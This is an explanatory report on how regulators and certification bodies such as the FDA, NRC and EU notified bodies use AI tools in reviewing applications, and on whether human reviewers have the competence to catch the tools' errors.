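# Reviewer competence in AI-assisted regulatory assessment

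## How AI is used in regulatory assessment

Regulatory assessment is the examination of evidence to establish whether a product, process or organisation meets the requirements that apply to it. A company that wants to sell a heart valve or run a nuclear reactor submits its evidence, often thousands of pages, and a qualified person reads it and is accountable for the conclusions. Medicines agencies tend to call this person a reviewer or assessor, while bodies that certify factories and offices usually say auditor. The reviewer produces findings, each of which states whether the applicant meets a particular requirement and gives the supporting evidence.

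Since about 2024, regulators and certifiers have been giving their reviewers AI systems that search and summarise these files and draft text about them. Many of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. A finding is machine-generated if it originates with such a system, or with a summary or ranking the system produced. The reviewer then has to decide whether to accept an existing finding, rather than build one from the evidence.

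### Who assesses what

Regulators are public authorities with the power to license. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may be sold in the country. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union together with the national agencies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and has its own AI tool, SimplifAI.

Certification bodies are mostly private organisations that carry out conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. They issue certificates to those that pass. Some are notified bodies, which a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell any but the simplest medical devices in Europe. The German testing association TÜV-Verband, in *Medizinprodukte*,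 describes notified bodies as acting for the state. Their reviewers examine a device's technical documentation, which contains design data, clinical data and reports from use in practice. They also audit the manufacturer, sometimes without warning.

Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and Germany's Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS), judge whether certification bodies, laboratories and inspectors are competent. The magazine article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* explains that European accreditation bodies also review one another through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation. An accreditation body examines the people, procedures and records of the organisation that assessed a product, such as a heart valve, rather than repeating the assessment. It can therefore detect weaknesses in how reviewers handle AI only if they show up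 in those people, procedures or records.

### The steps of an assessment

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary of conformity assessment, divides assessment into successive functions: selection, determination, review and decision. Regulators use other names, but a drug application goes through much the same sequence. So far, AI is used in every step except the decision.

Selection means deciding which requirements apply, which documents and samples to examine, and which sites to visit. When the FDA launched its AI tool Elsa in June 2025, it listed identifying high-priority inspection targets among the first uses. The lawyer Rachel Turow (2026) writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, an account of a Food and Drug Law Institute conference, that the agency has since begun a trial of one-day inspections, for which AI picks out low-risk facilities. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *How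 FDA itself is using AI*, describes trials of triage systems that scan thousands of pages of a submission for contradictions and for data that need an expert's attention. Errors at this stage are unusually hard to notice later, because reviewers can't check a document they never receive.

In determination, the reviewer establishes the facts by testing, inspecting, auditing or reading. AI systems are used here to summarise reports of side effects, compare product labels and search published literature. Turow reports an example that Steven Musser, a senior food scientist at the FDA, gave the conference. An AI tool may count 100 published papers that find a substance dangerous and three that find it safe, without assessing how well each study was done. Even if the count is accurate, three careful studies can outweigh a hundred poor ones. Musser perhaps overstated the limitation, since a language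 model will comment on study design if asked. But the reviewer has to know to ask and be able to judge the answer. Musser also said that the output can vary between queries, so two reviewers with the same file may start from different summaries.

On-site determination is a partial exception. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*, quotes Musser as doubting that an inspector could take in such information during an inspection. The FDA instead uses the technology before and after the visit, for instance to look for odd patterns in imports.

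Review is a second check of whether the evidence was suitable and the findings follow from it. In certification, someone who took no part in the determination normally does the review. AI is starting to be used for review too. In December 2025 the FDA gave all its staff "agentic" AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, and listed pre-market reviews and "review validation" among the intended uses. The FDA did not explain in the announcement what validation involves. If the same model drafts a summary and later checks the review based on it, the check could easily repeat an error from the summary.

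The decision is whether to grant or refuse the licence or certificate. FDA officials said in May 2026 that AI makes no regulatory decisions at the agency today, but they would not rule it out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Erik Vollebregt, a medical device lawyer, took a firmer position on notified bodies at a conference in Lisbon. He said that a human has to decide because the European rules rest on the qualification of people, not AI models, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Euro Convergence*.

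### Three degrees of reliance

An outsider needs to know both the step at which an organisation uses AI and how much the organisation relies on the output. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a March 2026 joint bulletin from UKAS and DAkkS, sorts the uses into three categories. It interprets existing requirements and creates no new ones.

The lowest category is purely administrative support, which by definition has no effect on decisions about conformity. The next is advisory or decision-support use, where the output feeds into the assessment and a person draws the conclusion. For this, the two bodies expect rigorous human competence, validation of the system, and a process for dealing with automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. The highest category is any attempt to delegate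 the decision itself. Current accreditation rules prohibit this, however good the software, because they require people to carry out the review and decision functions.

A program's category depends on how its output is used, so the same program can fall into more than one. UKAS and DAkkS use translation as their example. Software that translates an internal email about meeting times gives administrative support. When it translates technical documentation that a reviewer will use to determine the facts, it becomes part of the assessment, because a mistranslated test condition can change a finding. A certification body that classifies its tools only once, by product name, will therefore misclassify some uses.

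The line between decision support and delegation is harder to enforce because it depends on how the reviewer reaches the decision. Reviewers use AI as decision support when they weigh a machine-generated finding against the file before signing. If they sign because the finding reads well, they have delegated the decision, though the record may look identical in both cases.

### Elsa and HALO at the FDA

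The FDA's use of AI is the best documented, partly because its leaders talked about it often. In May 2025 the agency announced that it had completed its first trial of generative AI with scientific reviewers and would extend the technology to the whole agency by 30 June. On 2 June it launched Elsa, a language model for reading, writing and summarising that ran in a secure environment. The agency stated that Elsa did not train on data from regulated companies.

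Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that, within days, some staff had found Elsa accurate and helpful while others had got wrong answers. Later that month Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, told an industry meeting that Elsa "can't hallucinate", meaning it could not invent facts or sources, because it had to give citations when working on documents. Walsh then narrowed the claim in *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (RAPS, 2025), a report by the professional society for regulatory affairs. He said it held only when staff directed Elsa to a document library and required it to cite, and that in ordinary use Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model.

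Even the narrower claim is a strong one. A compulsory citation lets the reviewer open the document and confirm that it exists, but it doesn't establish that the document supports the sentence or show what a summary has left out.

In July 2025 CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Some said Elsa was useful for meeting notes and summaries. Three said it cited studies that do not exist or misrepresented real research, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Employees also asked it simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, and got confident wrong answers. One said anything that staff had no time to double-check was unreliable. NBC Palm Springs (2025), in its version of the CNN story, noted that Elsa also lacked access to many of the documents that a review needs.

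A government spokesperson said that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and had relied on "disgruntled former employees" who had never used the current version of Elsa. Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate and got no answer. Engadget reported in *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had not heard those specific concerns and stressed that use of the tool was voluntary. According to Futurism, however, Walsh conceded to CNN that Elsa could hallucinate.

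The two sides largely agree that the fault existed but disagree about how common it was. Neither gave a number, and the error rate can't be established from a handful of anonymous employees' accounts or a press statement. The agency has since moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*), so the 2025 complaints are little evidence of how often the current version errs.

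That version, Elsa 4.0, came out on 6 May 2026. The FDA says it can generate documents, analyse numerical data, draw charts, turn scanned pages into searchable text, and run agents that staff set up for themselves. On the same day the agency announced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that merges more than 40 systems for applications and submissions. Until then staff had to upload documents to Elsa by hand. The agency has begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that, in Walsh's words, "Elsa sits on top of our data."

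Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new implantable surgical device, who may need the FDA's earlier files on it, its clearances of similar devices, the main clinical trial and the database of adverse events. Reviewers used to search a separate system for each, but a single HALO query can now cover them all. This could save a lot of time, since officials said at a conference Turow attended that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information. But reviewers who collected the documents themselves knew which ones they had found and where they had not looked. The software now does the collecting, and Athni warns that an error in retrieval or synthesis can carry through the whole review.

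The FDA says that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation," but it does not explain how they do this or report how many errors they find. After the launch, Hogan Lovells still listed the extent of hallucination as an open question. The agency's automated framework, REN Bench, validates the output of language models against the agency's own datasets, according to Turow, but it does not test the reviewers.

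AI use at the FDA has become routine. Walsh spoke of about 6,000 weekly users in June 2025. By December the agency put voluntary use at more than 70% of staff, and in April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. It is less clear what they use the tools for, since these figures count a summary of a meeting the same as a summary of a pivotal trial. NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* pointed out a discrepancy between Makary's prediction that Elsa would revolutionise approvals and his statement to CNN that most staff used it to organise things, find studies and summarise meetings.

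Most of the people who built the FDA's AI programme have left, including Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, who had all gone by late July 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that former officials were unsure who was now in charge of AI across the agency. In September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence and appointed Jared Seehafer, as reported in BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA's stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. The agency's direction on AI has not changed. In November the FDA (2026) updated its pages on AI, which now call the technology "super intelligence" because a presidential order directs federal agencies to use that term. The National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports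 that staff may use it in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations. UKAS and DAkkS would class this use as decision support. The article also reports that one council oversees external policy and another oversees internal operations.

### Medicines agencies and notified bodies in Europe

European medicines regulators have moved with less publicity and, on the whole, towards smaller tools. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) describes Scientific Explorer, a search tool that regulators across the EU have had since March 2024. It first covered the EMA's past scientific advice to companies developing medicines, and in 2025 the agency added information on initial applications to market human medicines. An assessor can use it to see how regulators handled a similar question before, which is more relevant to consistency between decisions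 than to the facts of the new file.

The Swedish Medical Products Agency shares a toolbox with other EU regulators that finds relevant guidelines and earlier assessment reports. Since 2025 it has included REGULUS, a generative system that processes documents and answers regulatory questions. In the same year, workshops with national authorities collected 61 possible uses of AI, including drafting, summarising and quality assurance. The network plans a shared library of validated prompts for these three tasks, so that assessors can reuse instructions already tested by colleagues in other countries. The report finds gaps in research on AI tools for regulatory assessment itself, including how to validate and audit the models.

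Notified bodies are short of time, which gives them a more pressing reason to adopt AI. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a vendor's press release, cites a European Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said that a certificate under the EU's medical device regulation takes more than 13 months. Binding time limits for these assessments apply from 25 February 2027. The vendor sells software that checks a file on arrival and drafts the assessment report, and it advertises 21.2% less time per assessment. It publishes no figure on whether reviewers who use the product miss more or fewer problems.

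TÜV SÜD, a large German notified body, has built its own system, IDAS (Intelligent Document Analysis Solution), and trained it on data from manufacturers who volunteered. According to Al-Faruque, Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD told the Lisbon conference that IDAS is most valuable for simple tasks. It checks whether a file is complete, compares blocks of text for consistency, recognises references so that a reviewer can see whether the manufacturer cites the right standards, marks changes between versions and runs searches. TÜV SÜD is also considering letting IDAS communicate directly with a manufacturer's AI. But Fischer insisted that people must base decisions on the documentation itself, never on a model's summary of it.

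GMED, another notified body, chose to adopt AI more slowly than TÜV SÜD. It first built GMED Connect, an online portal meant to handle applications from registration to certificate, and then began to consider which parts of the portal needed AI. Tom Patten of GMED described considerable concern about cybersecurity and discussions about how to examine manufacturers' data without moving it out of the manufacturers' systems. For simple tasks such as pre-assessment checks, GMED is nonetheless taking a similar approach to TÜV SÜD. The two bodies differ in how they handle data, but neither proposes to let software certify anything.

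Individual reviewers may be adopting AI faster than their employers. Vollebregt noticed that some notified bodies' auditors were suddenly sending manufacturers more questions, and more polished ones, and took this as a clear sign that somebody was using AI.

### The human check as the main safeguard

These organisations all say that a person will notice when the AI is wrong. In 2025, Walsh described the FDA's staff as brilliant people who know when something is not right, and said that several layers of colleagues look at everything before it leaves the agency. Fischer and Patten also trust human checks, although Patten remarked that people look for the easiest path and that AI offers a very convenient one.

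The answer may be correct, but it is an empirical claim, and none of these statements includes a catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten is a strong safeguard, while one who catches two in ten adds little protection. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because both approve most of the AI's output and both can point to a procedure that says a qualified person checked it. As long as the law and the accreditation rules rely entirely on the reviewer's check, somebody has to measure how well reviewers perform it.

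## What AI-assisted review assumes about the human reviewer

In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, estimates that AI gets a safety document "between 70 and 90%" of the way. The expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. If a draft is 80% right, the other 20% isn't marked, so the expert has to examine the whole draft.

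The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the same promise. Its chief enterprise architect, Nicholas Buggs, told a symposium that experts are "always validating" the AI's output, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The NRC also publishes its review procedures and some of its prompts, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what that validation would take.

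### What has to be true for the check to work

Saying that "a human checks the output" assumes at least six things about the reviewer: that they could do the task unaided, can open the sources, have enough time, would notice what is missing, know where the tool is unreliable, and have the authority to disagree.

A reviewer's unaided ability matters even when the AI's source is easy to check. Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, put questions about the Farley nuclear plant to a language model that could search 6,662 pages of documents. The model was small and is now old, so the tests illustrate kinds of error, not how often current systems make them. One question asked for the design pressure of the containment, the structure that holds in steam and radioactive material after an accident. The model answered 55 psig (pounds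 per square inch above atmospheric pressure), but Farley's figure is 54. The search had found a generic document for plants of that type, which gives 55 in square brackets, probably to mark a value that each plant should replace with its own. A reviewer who knows this convention would catch the error, but one who doesn't could open the source, see 55 and take the answer as confirmed.

Access to sources matters because a correct answer can have a faulty basis. In another of these tests, the model gave the right pressure but cited Table 6.2-6, which doesn't contain it; the value was on page 6.2-6. In a third, it answered from its training data and had no supporting page. Under NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), information from the plant's owner that a decision relies on must be on the official record and under oath. A reviewer therefore can't rely on even a true statement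 about the plant until they find the document that supports it.

AI-assisted review assumes that reviewers have enough time to check the AI's work, and this is the assumption managers control most directly. The NRC aims to complete reviews of requests to raise a reactor's power in six, nine or twelve months, depending on the size of the increase. It also instructs managers to compare the hours reviewers charge with estimates and with the savings they expect from similar past reviews. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, projects that AI could cut the time for nuclear regulatory review by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. If an agency builds such projections into its schedules before anyone has measured how long a careful check takes, reviewers will have to check less carefully.

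Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a tool based on GPT-4o, already an old model, drafted one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The researchers varied how closely a passage had to match the request before the tool would use it. With a loose setting, the draft included many features that are common in nuclear plants but that the project's documents didn't clearly support. With the strictest setting, the draft was coherent but left out the wind and snow loads given in the baseline version. A reader would notice the gap only if they already expected those figures.

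Subject experts don't automatically know where the tool fails. The search component in that study could not read tables or images, which helps explain why the draft lacked many design parameters. A reviewer who knew this would go straight to the tables. Participants in an international project described in the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* concluded that nuclear workers must gain expertise in any AI tools they adopt. They will also have to update that expertise as the tools change. The government cloud service that hosted GPT-4o planned to retire the model a month after the study came out, and its replacement will have different weaknesses.

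NRC staff may decline to follow an earlier decision, but they must explain why in the safety evaluation, the document that gives the basis for the agency's decision. They must also consider whether a change of position amounts to a "backfit", a new demand on an existing plant that needs its own justification. These rules protect companies from arbitrary treatment. But when software proposes a precedent, they also let a reviewer accept it with little effort while requiring the reviewer to justify rejecting it in writing.

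Strength in one of these respects doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an expert who doesn't have time to open the file can only judge whether the text sounds right.

### The expertise each task requires

A completeness check establishes whether an application contains everything the rules require. Software can pass a section that has the right heading but lacks the required content. In Sinha Roy and colleagues' draft, sections regularly described the kind of information that belonged in them without supplying it, which a superficial check could easily miss. To catch this, the reviewer has to know what each section must demonstrate. Otherwise the agency accepts an incomplete application, and a specialist finds the gap months later, if one happens to read that part closely. Under the NRC's procedures, the project manager is to talk to all the reviewers at this stage, partly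 to keep anything from "falling through the cracks".

A reviewer who compares an application with a precedent needs to understand both cases. Under the procedures, staff should check that an earlier evaluation suits the new request, meets current expectations and is the final version, and should replace details of the old plant with those of the new one. Software can show that two applications use similar words and may suggest which differences matter, but an engineer has to judge whether the suggestion is right. The draft that Sinha Roy and colleagues studied gave the reactor's thermal output as 600 megawatts, although the planned test facility can host at most 20. An expert guessed that the model was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. A reviewer without that background may apply reasoning that was sound for another plant, and the mistake will look well supported because the reasoning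 comes from a genuine official document.

To check a summary, a reviewer needs either the original or a firm expectation of what the original contains. A tally like Musser's doesn't reflect the quality of the papers it includes. A reviewer who is given one and can't judge the studies will reason correctly from a misleading premise, and a colleague who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong with it.

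A draft finding is harder to review, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the argument that leads from the evidence to the requirement. The experts who read the AI-drafted chapter found that it included boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other reactor technologies and were not safety features of this design. A specialist would spot this error at once, but a newcomer would see a competent description of real safety equipment. Mapes and colleagues found a similar but smaller error. Their model expanded MSLB as "minor stationary leak" instead of "main steam line break", a serious accident, but still answered the question about containment pressure correctly. If nobody notices such errors, the agency signs a finding whose stated basis is false, even if the conclusion is true.

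Triage, in which a reviewer decides how closely to examine each part of an application, needs the broadest expertise. The reviewer has to know how each part could fail before anyone has analysed it. If the reviewer lacks that knowledge, a specialist who would have found a problem may never look for it.

### SimplifAI and the three bins

SimplifAI is the NRC's internal chatbot. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), it launched in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents rather than the web. The agency has since developed "companions", versions of the chatbot for particular jobs, with standing instructions, curated documents and ready-made prompts. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes two, one for project managers and one for technical reviewers.

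A power uprate raises the maximum power at which a reactor may run. The NRC distinguishes uprates of up to 2%, which rely on more accurate measurement, from larger ones of up to 7% and up to 20%. More power means more heat and steam, which can affect almost any part of the plant, so the review guidance covers about 120 technical areas. Seventeen specialist branches share the work.

The NRC wants to concentrate its power uprate reviews on the areas that matter most for safety. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a white paper from the industry's trade association, links this plan to a presidential order to reduce review times. Cusumano's *Graded Approach to Power Uprate Reviews* describes how review areas are sorted into three bins. Bin 1 gets minimal review because the uprate will probably not affect the system, as with some heating and ventilation equipment. The safety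 evaluation might cover all these areas in a single table. Bin 2 gets moderate review. Bin 3 gets detailed review, for instance because the area is risk-significant, loses a lot of safety margin or ends up near a regulatory limit. The guidance was still a draft when the NRC presented it in December 2025.

Nakanishi's slides demonstrate a prompt that applies this scheme to a sample application. The prompt instructs SimplifAI to read the guidance, put each numbered technical section of an application into bin 1, 2 or 3, and return a table with an explanation and the criterion used. The slides place the screening in the project manager's companion, which they describe as useful for "routine, administrative tasks". Under the British and German accreditation bodies' scheme, which doesn't bind the NRC, the screening would count as decision support because its result affects how thoroughly people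 examine the plant.

Suppose an application says the uprate will not affect a component, when the higher steam flow will shake it. Relying on that description, the model puts the component in bin 1 and gives a reason that fits the guidance. The project manager reads the row, finds the reason sensible and moves on to the next of about 120 rows. The specialists then spend little or no time on the component, and the final evaluation lists it in a table of areas that needed minimal review.

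This never produces a visibly wrong number or a false citation. A reviewer can check a wrong design pressure against the plant's documents, but the best evidence that an area is in the wrong bin is the detailed analysis that the bin made unnecessary. An auditor who later reads the file will see that the agency considered every area and recorded a reason for each.

Even a low error rate can make at least one mistake likely across many areas. If each of 120 areas had an independent 1% chance of being put in too low a bin, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the same arithmetic applies to people who sort by hand. A specialist soon notices the wasted effort when the model puts a harmless area in bin 3, but probably no one reports anything when it puts a dangerous area in bin 1. Staff experience will therefore tend to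 make the sorting look safer than it is.

The prompt asks for the criterion behind each choice, which a knowledgeable reader can challenge. The categories alone don't determine the choice, since Cusumano gives exactly the same examples for bins 2 and 3, including "certain accident analyses". Someone has to judge how much the uprate changes the particular system. Nakanishi doesn't say who confirms the bins. No project manager has the combined expertise of 17 branches, but each branch could check its own share, about seven areas on average.

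Misdirected scrutiny is an old problem. Unit 2 at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois began running at higher power in March 2002. That June, according to an NRC notice to other plants, a cover plate broke loose from its steam dryer, which removes moisture from steam before it reaches the turbine. The dryer failed again a year later, and the NRC (2003) recorded significant cracking and broken internal braces. The increased steam flow had created an unexpected acoustic resonance, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating*. John Sieber, a member of the committee that advised on the power increase, later recalled at an NRC meeting that members had worried about the increased flow, but mostly about corrosion rather than vibration and cracking.

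At Quad Cities, experienced people working without AI identified the right physical change but concentrated on the wrong consequence, and their mistake became apparent only once the plant was running. A steam dryer has no safety function, but loose pieces of it can damage equipment that does, so a quick sort by safety function might well have ranked it low. Today a model that can search the NRC's records would probably flag steam dryers, perhaps more reliably than a busy project manager, but those records are less useful for predicting a failure that has not yet happened anywhere.

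### Expert assistance and inexperienced staff

The NRC describes SimplifAI as a tool that supports professional judgement. Buggs told FedScoop that users would "take their institutional knowledge" and build it into the way they use the tool. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, hopes the tool will instead give users that knowledge. In September 2026, describing what success would look like, she said she hoped to hear that "a newer employee could easily tap into decades of institutional knowledge" (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*).

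Both can be right if the knowledge is a written record. The NRC has approved 172 power uprates since 1977, by Mapes and colleagues' count, and its files contain the questions that earlier reviewers asked. SimplifAI's companion for technical reviewers has a function that checks a new application against such questions. A new reviewer who sees what experienced colleagues asked, and then reads the documents, will probably do better work and learn something.

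The hope is harder to justify when the newcomer asks for a conclusion. The safeguard then depends on the newcomer recognising a bad answer, which takes the same knowledge the tool was supposed to provide. In the study by Sinha Roy and colleagues, the team that generated the safety chapter had no nuclear safety specialists. The report presents this as a strength of the tool, but it took specialists to find what was wrong with the text. The tool reduced the expertise needed to produce a plausible draft much more than the expertise needed to check it.

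Carusone seems aware of this, since she also wants employees to know how to validate and challenge an output, and when human judgement must prevail. The agency has reason to hurry. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that it was losing its most senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. But AI training can't teach someone which accident analyses to question.

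### Whether the work itself produces the understanding

Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers, make a more fundamental objection in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute. Licensing exists to make a company show that it understands and controls the risks of running a nuclear plant. Its engineers gain that understanding by identifying hazards, comparing designs and working out what happens when equipment fails. The licensing documents record their reasoning. If a language model writes the documents, the company can have them without its engineers having done that reasoning.

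Guerra and Khlaaf argue that human review can't fix this. A generated text may sound convincing and follow the required format but contain subtle errors and omissions that even experts will find hard to spot because of automation bias. A check careful enough to counteract the bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They also cite a NASA literature review from March 2025, which found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the performance of the people who supervise it. The NASA researchers warned that automation changes the human's role in a way that might "set the human up to fail."

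The official case for AI starts from the volume of documents that staff must review. The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) proposes to automate document review and data analysis so that staff can spend more time on oversight, inspection and research. The Department of Energy (2026) reports a test in which an AI system converted an existing safety analysis into 208 pages of an NRC licence application in one day, a task that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The system also listed missing information. An expert then evaluated the text and found it rigorous. The department's principle is that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate.

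Guerra and Khlaaf's strongest point is about understanding, and it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Even if a generated analysis were flawless, its owner wouldn't understand it unless someone worked through it. This argument has more force against a model that produces the hazard analysis itself than against the AI in the department's test, which mostly rearranged an existing safety analysis for another regulator. Engineers learn little from moving paragraphs between formats, although someone must still decide whether an analysis written for one regulator satisfies the other.

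Their claim that checking takes longer than writing is weaker. They point to a 2025 study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but both the tools and the task were different. The specialists in the Idaho study expected the AI draft to save about 50% of the writing time, even with an outdated model, though nobody timed the work. A simple calculation also supports the department. Even if its "team" were one person working 40 hours a week for four weeks, a checker could spend about 46 minutes on every page before the saving disappeared. That is plenty of time for reformatted text, but perhaps not for a page that summarises a complicated accident calculation.

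The department reported how long the AI took to generate the document, but not how long the expert took to evaluate it, how many errors the expert found or how many a second expert would have found. With a single evaluator and no known errors to look for, the test can't show whether the document was good or the evaluator was lenient. The department's planned improvements include an AI agent that will review the AI's documents and, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, a tool to record and resolve discrepancies. Neither would show whether the human reviewer can find an error unaided.

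Guerra and Khlaaf write mainly about applicants, but their reasoning extends to the regulator, whose reviewers also come to understand a plant by working through its analysis. The NRC already makes use of this in its procedures, which call for reviewers to draft their safety evaluation before they send questions to the company, so that the "holes" in the draft show what information is missing. SimplifAI's technical companion offers templates for these evaluations. A template with blanks would preserve the practice, because the reviewer would still find out which blanks can't be filled from the application. If the model fills the blanks with plausible text, the reviewer can no longer use them to see what is missing.

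## The qualifications that laws and standards require of reviewers

Laws and standards already determine who may act as a reviewer, and most predate today's language models. They require education, experience and training, and a few recent ones also require some knowledge of AI. The protection these requirements give depends on whether people who meet them can also find mistakes in a well-written draft.

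### Degrees and experience under the Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is unusually specific about staff qualifications. Its Annex VII sets out what an organisation needs to become a notified body, and section 3.2 gives the criteria for staff. Each notified body writes its own detailed criteria for every function and type of device, but these must include the following:

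| Role | Education | Experience | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviewer, who examines technical documentation | Degree or equivalent in a relevant subject, such as medicine, pharmacy or engineering | Four years in healthcare products or related work, including two with the device, its technology or the scientific aspect under assessment | Knowledge of device law, standards, risk management and clinical evaluation |
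| Site auditor, who audits the manufacturer's quality system | The same | Four years in healthcare products or related work, including two in quality management | Training in auditing techniques |
| Final reviewer or decision-maker | No particular degree | Comprehensive experience, with no set number of years | Employment by the notified body itself; knowledge of device law and technology |

Final reviewers and decision-makers have to meet the knowledge and experience requirements as a group, so one of them may know little about the device under review. This is reasonable if they can rely on a specialist's own findings. But if the specialist has only approved an AI's draft, the person who signs the certificate would find that hard to notice.

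The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025) explains how national authorities read these criteria. It isn't legally binding, but notified bodies must take such guidance into account. It allows product reviewers to gain their two years of specialised experience inside a notified body. As a guideline, five full assessments of technical documentation in the relevant device category over at least two years are enough, but the notified body must still consider whether the person needs further assessments under supervision.

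This guideline assumes that people learn from the assessments they carry out. Someone who worked out five sets of findings from the evidence and someone who edited five AI drafts could both present five finished reports, but nobody could tell from the reports alone how much the second person had learnt.

If the evidence of experience is insufficient, the group recommends close supervision, for instance through a "mirror review", in which a trainee and an experienced reviewer examine the same file at the same time and the experienced reviewer then assesses the trainee's work. This is fairly close to a test of judgement, because the trainee's result can be compared with another. But both reviewers can miss the same problem, particularly if they start from the same AI summary. Unless the file contains known errors, the comparison measures only how far the trainee agrees with the experienced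 reviewer.

The group sets a minimum of one authorised person for each role and device category when an organisation first applies to become a notified body. It recommends two, and expects two by the time authorities re-assess the organisation. If there is only one, a colleague can check the reasoning in that person's findings but may not know the device well enough to question the premises.

The group's interpretation of "employed" also rules out an AI as final reviewer, although the rule is aimed at subcontractors. The notified body must have an employment contract with the reviewer, supervise their work and receive reports directly from them. The rule does not prevent an employee from signing a text that software wrote.

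The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the regulation whose criteria appear in the table. The Commission mainly wants to simplify the rules, reduce manufacturers' administrative work and make certification cheaper and more predictable. It also found that assessment practices diverge, and it wants its own experts and those of other member states to help monitor notified bodies. Their monitoring visits could reveal differences in how reviewers use AI, although the Commission's stated reason for them is consistency.

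### Competence in the certification standards

The standards for certification bodies leave more of the detail to the bodies themselves. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, such as a factory's system for controlling quality or its effects on the environment. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. Neither prescribes a degree or a number of years of experience for all auditors.

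Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body must determine the knowledge and skills people need for each function, technical area and type of management system. An annex lists subjects that these criteria must cover, which for auditors include audit principles, the client's business sector, interviewing and report-writing. The body must evaluate people against the criteria before they start and monitor them afterwards, partly by observing auditors on site. It must also show that its evaluation methods are effective. Another annex, which is advisory, describes five methods: reviewing records, collecting feedback, interviewing, observing and setting examinations.

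The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 similarly requires the certification body to set criteria for each function, train people, show that they are competent, formally authorise them and monitor their performance. People who took no part in the evaluation must carry out the review and make the decision. This separation helps protect against one colleague's carelessness or conflict of interest, but it is less useful against an omission in an AI summary that everybody has read.

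Both standards can cover AI-assisted review without mentioning it. If an auditor's job now includes judging AI output, the necessary skills belong in the certification body's criteria, and the body has to evaluate whether its auditors have them. But a body that still describes the job as "document review" could keep its old criteria and appear to comply, unless someone from the accreditation body noticed that the work had changed.

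ISO 19011, which has a new edition from 2026, is by contrast a guideline for auditing management systems. Its advice on digital tools binds a certification body only if a certification scheme, a contract or the body's own procedures adopt it. The 2018 edition already listed tests as a way to evaluate auditors, along with interviews, observation and reviews of their records. Certification bodies have therefore long had an accepted method for measuring a skill, but they choose whether to apply it to work with AI.

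### The EU AI Act

Four articles of the EU's AI Act deal with human competence, but only one clearly applies to an organisation simply because it uses AI to review files.

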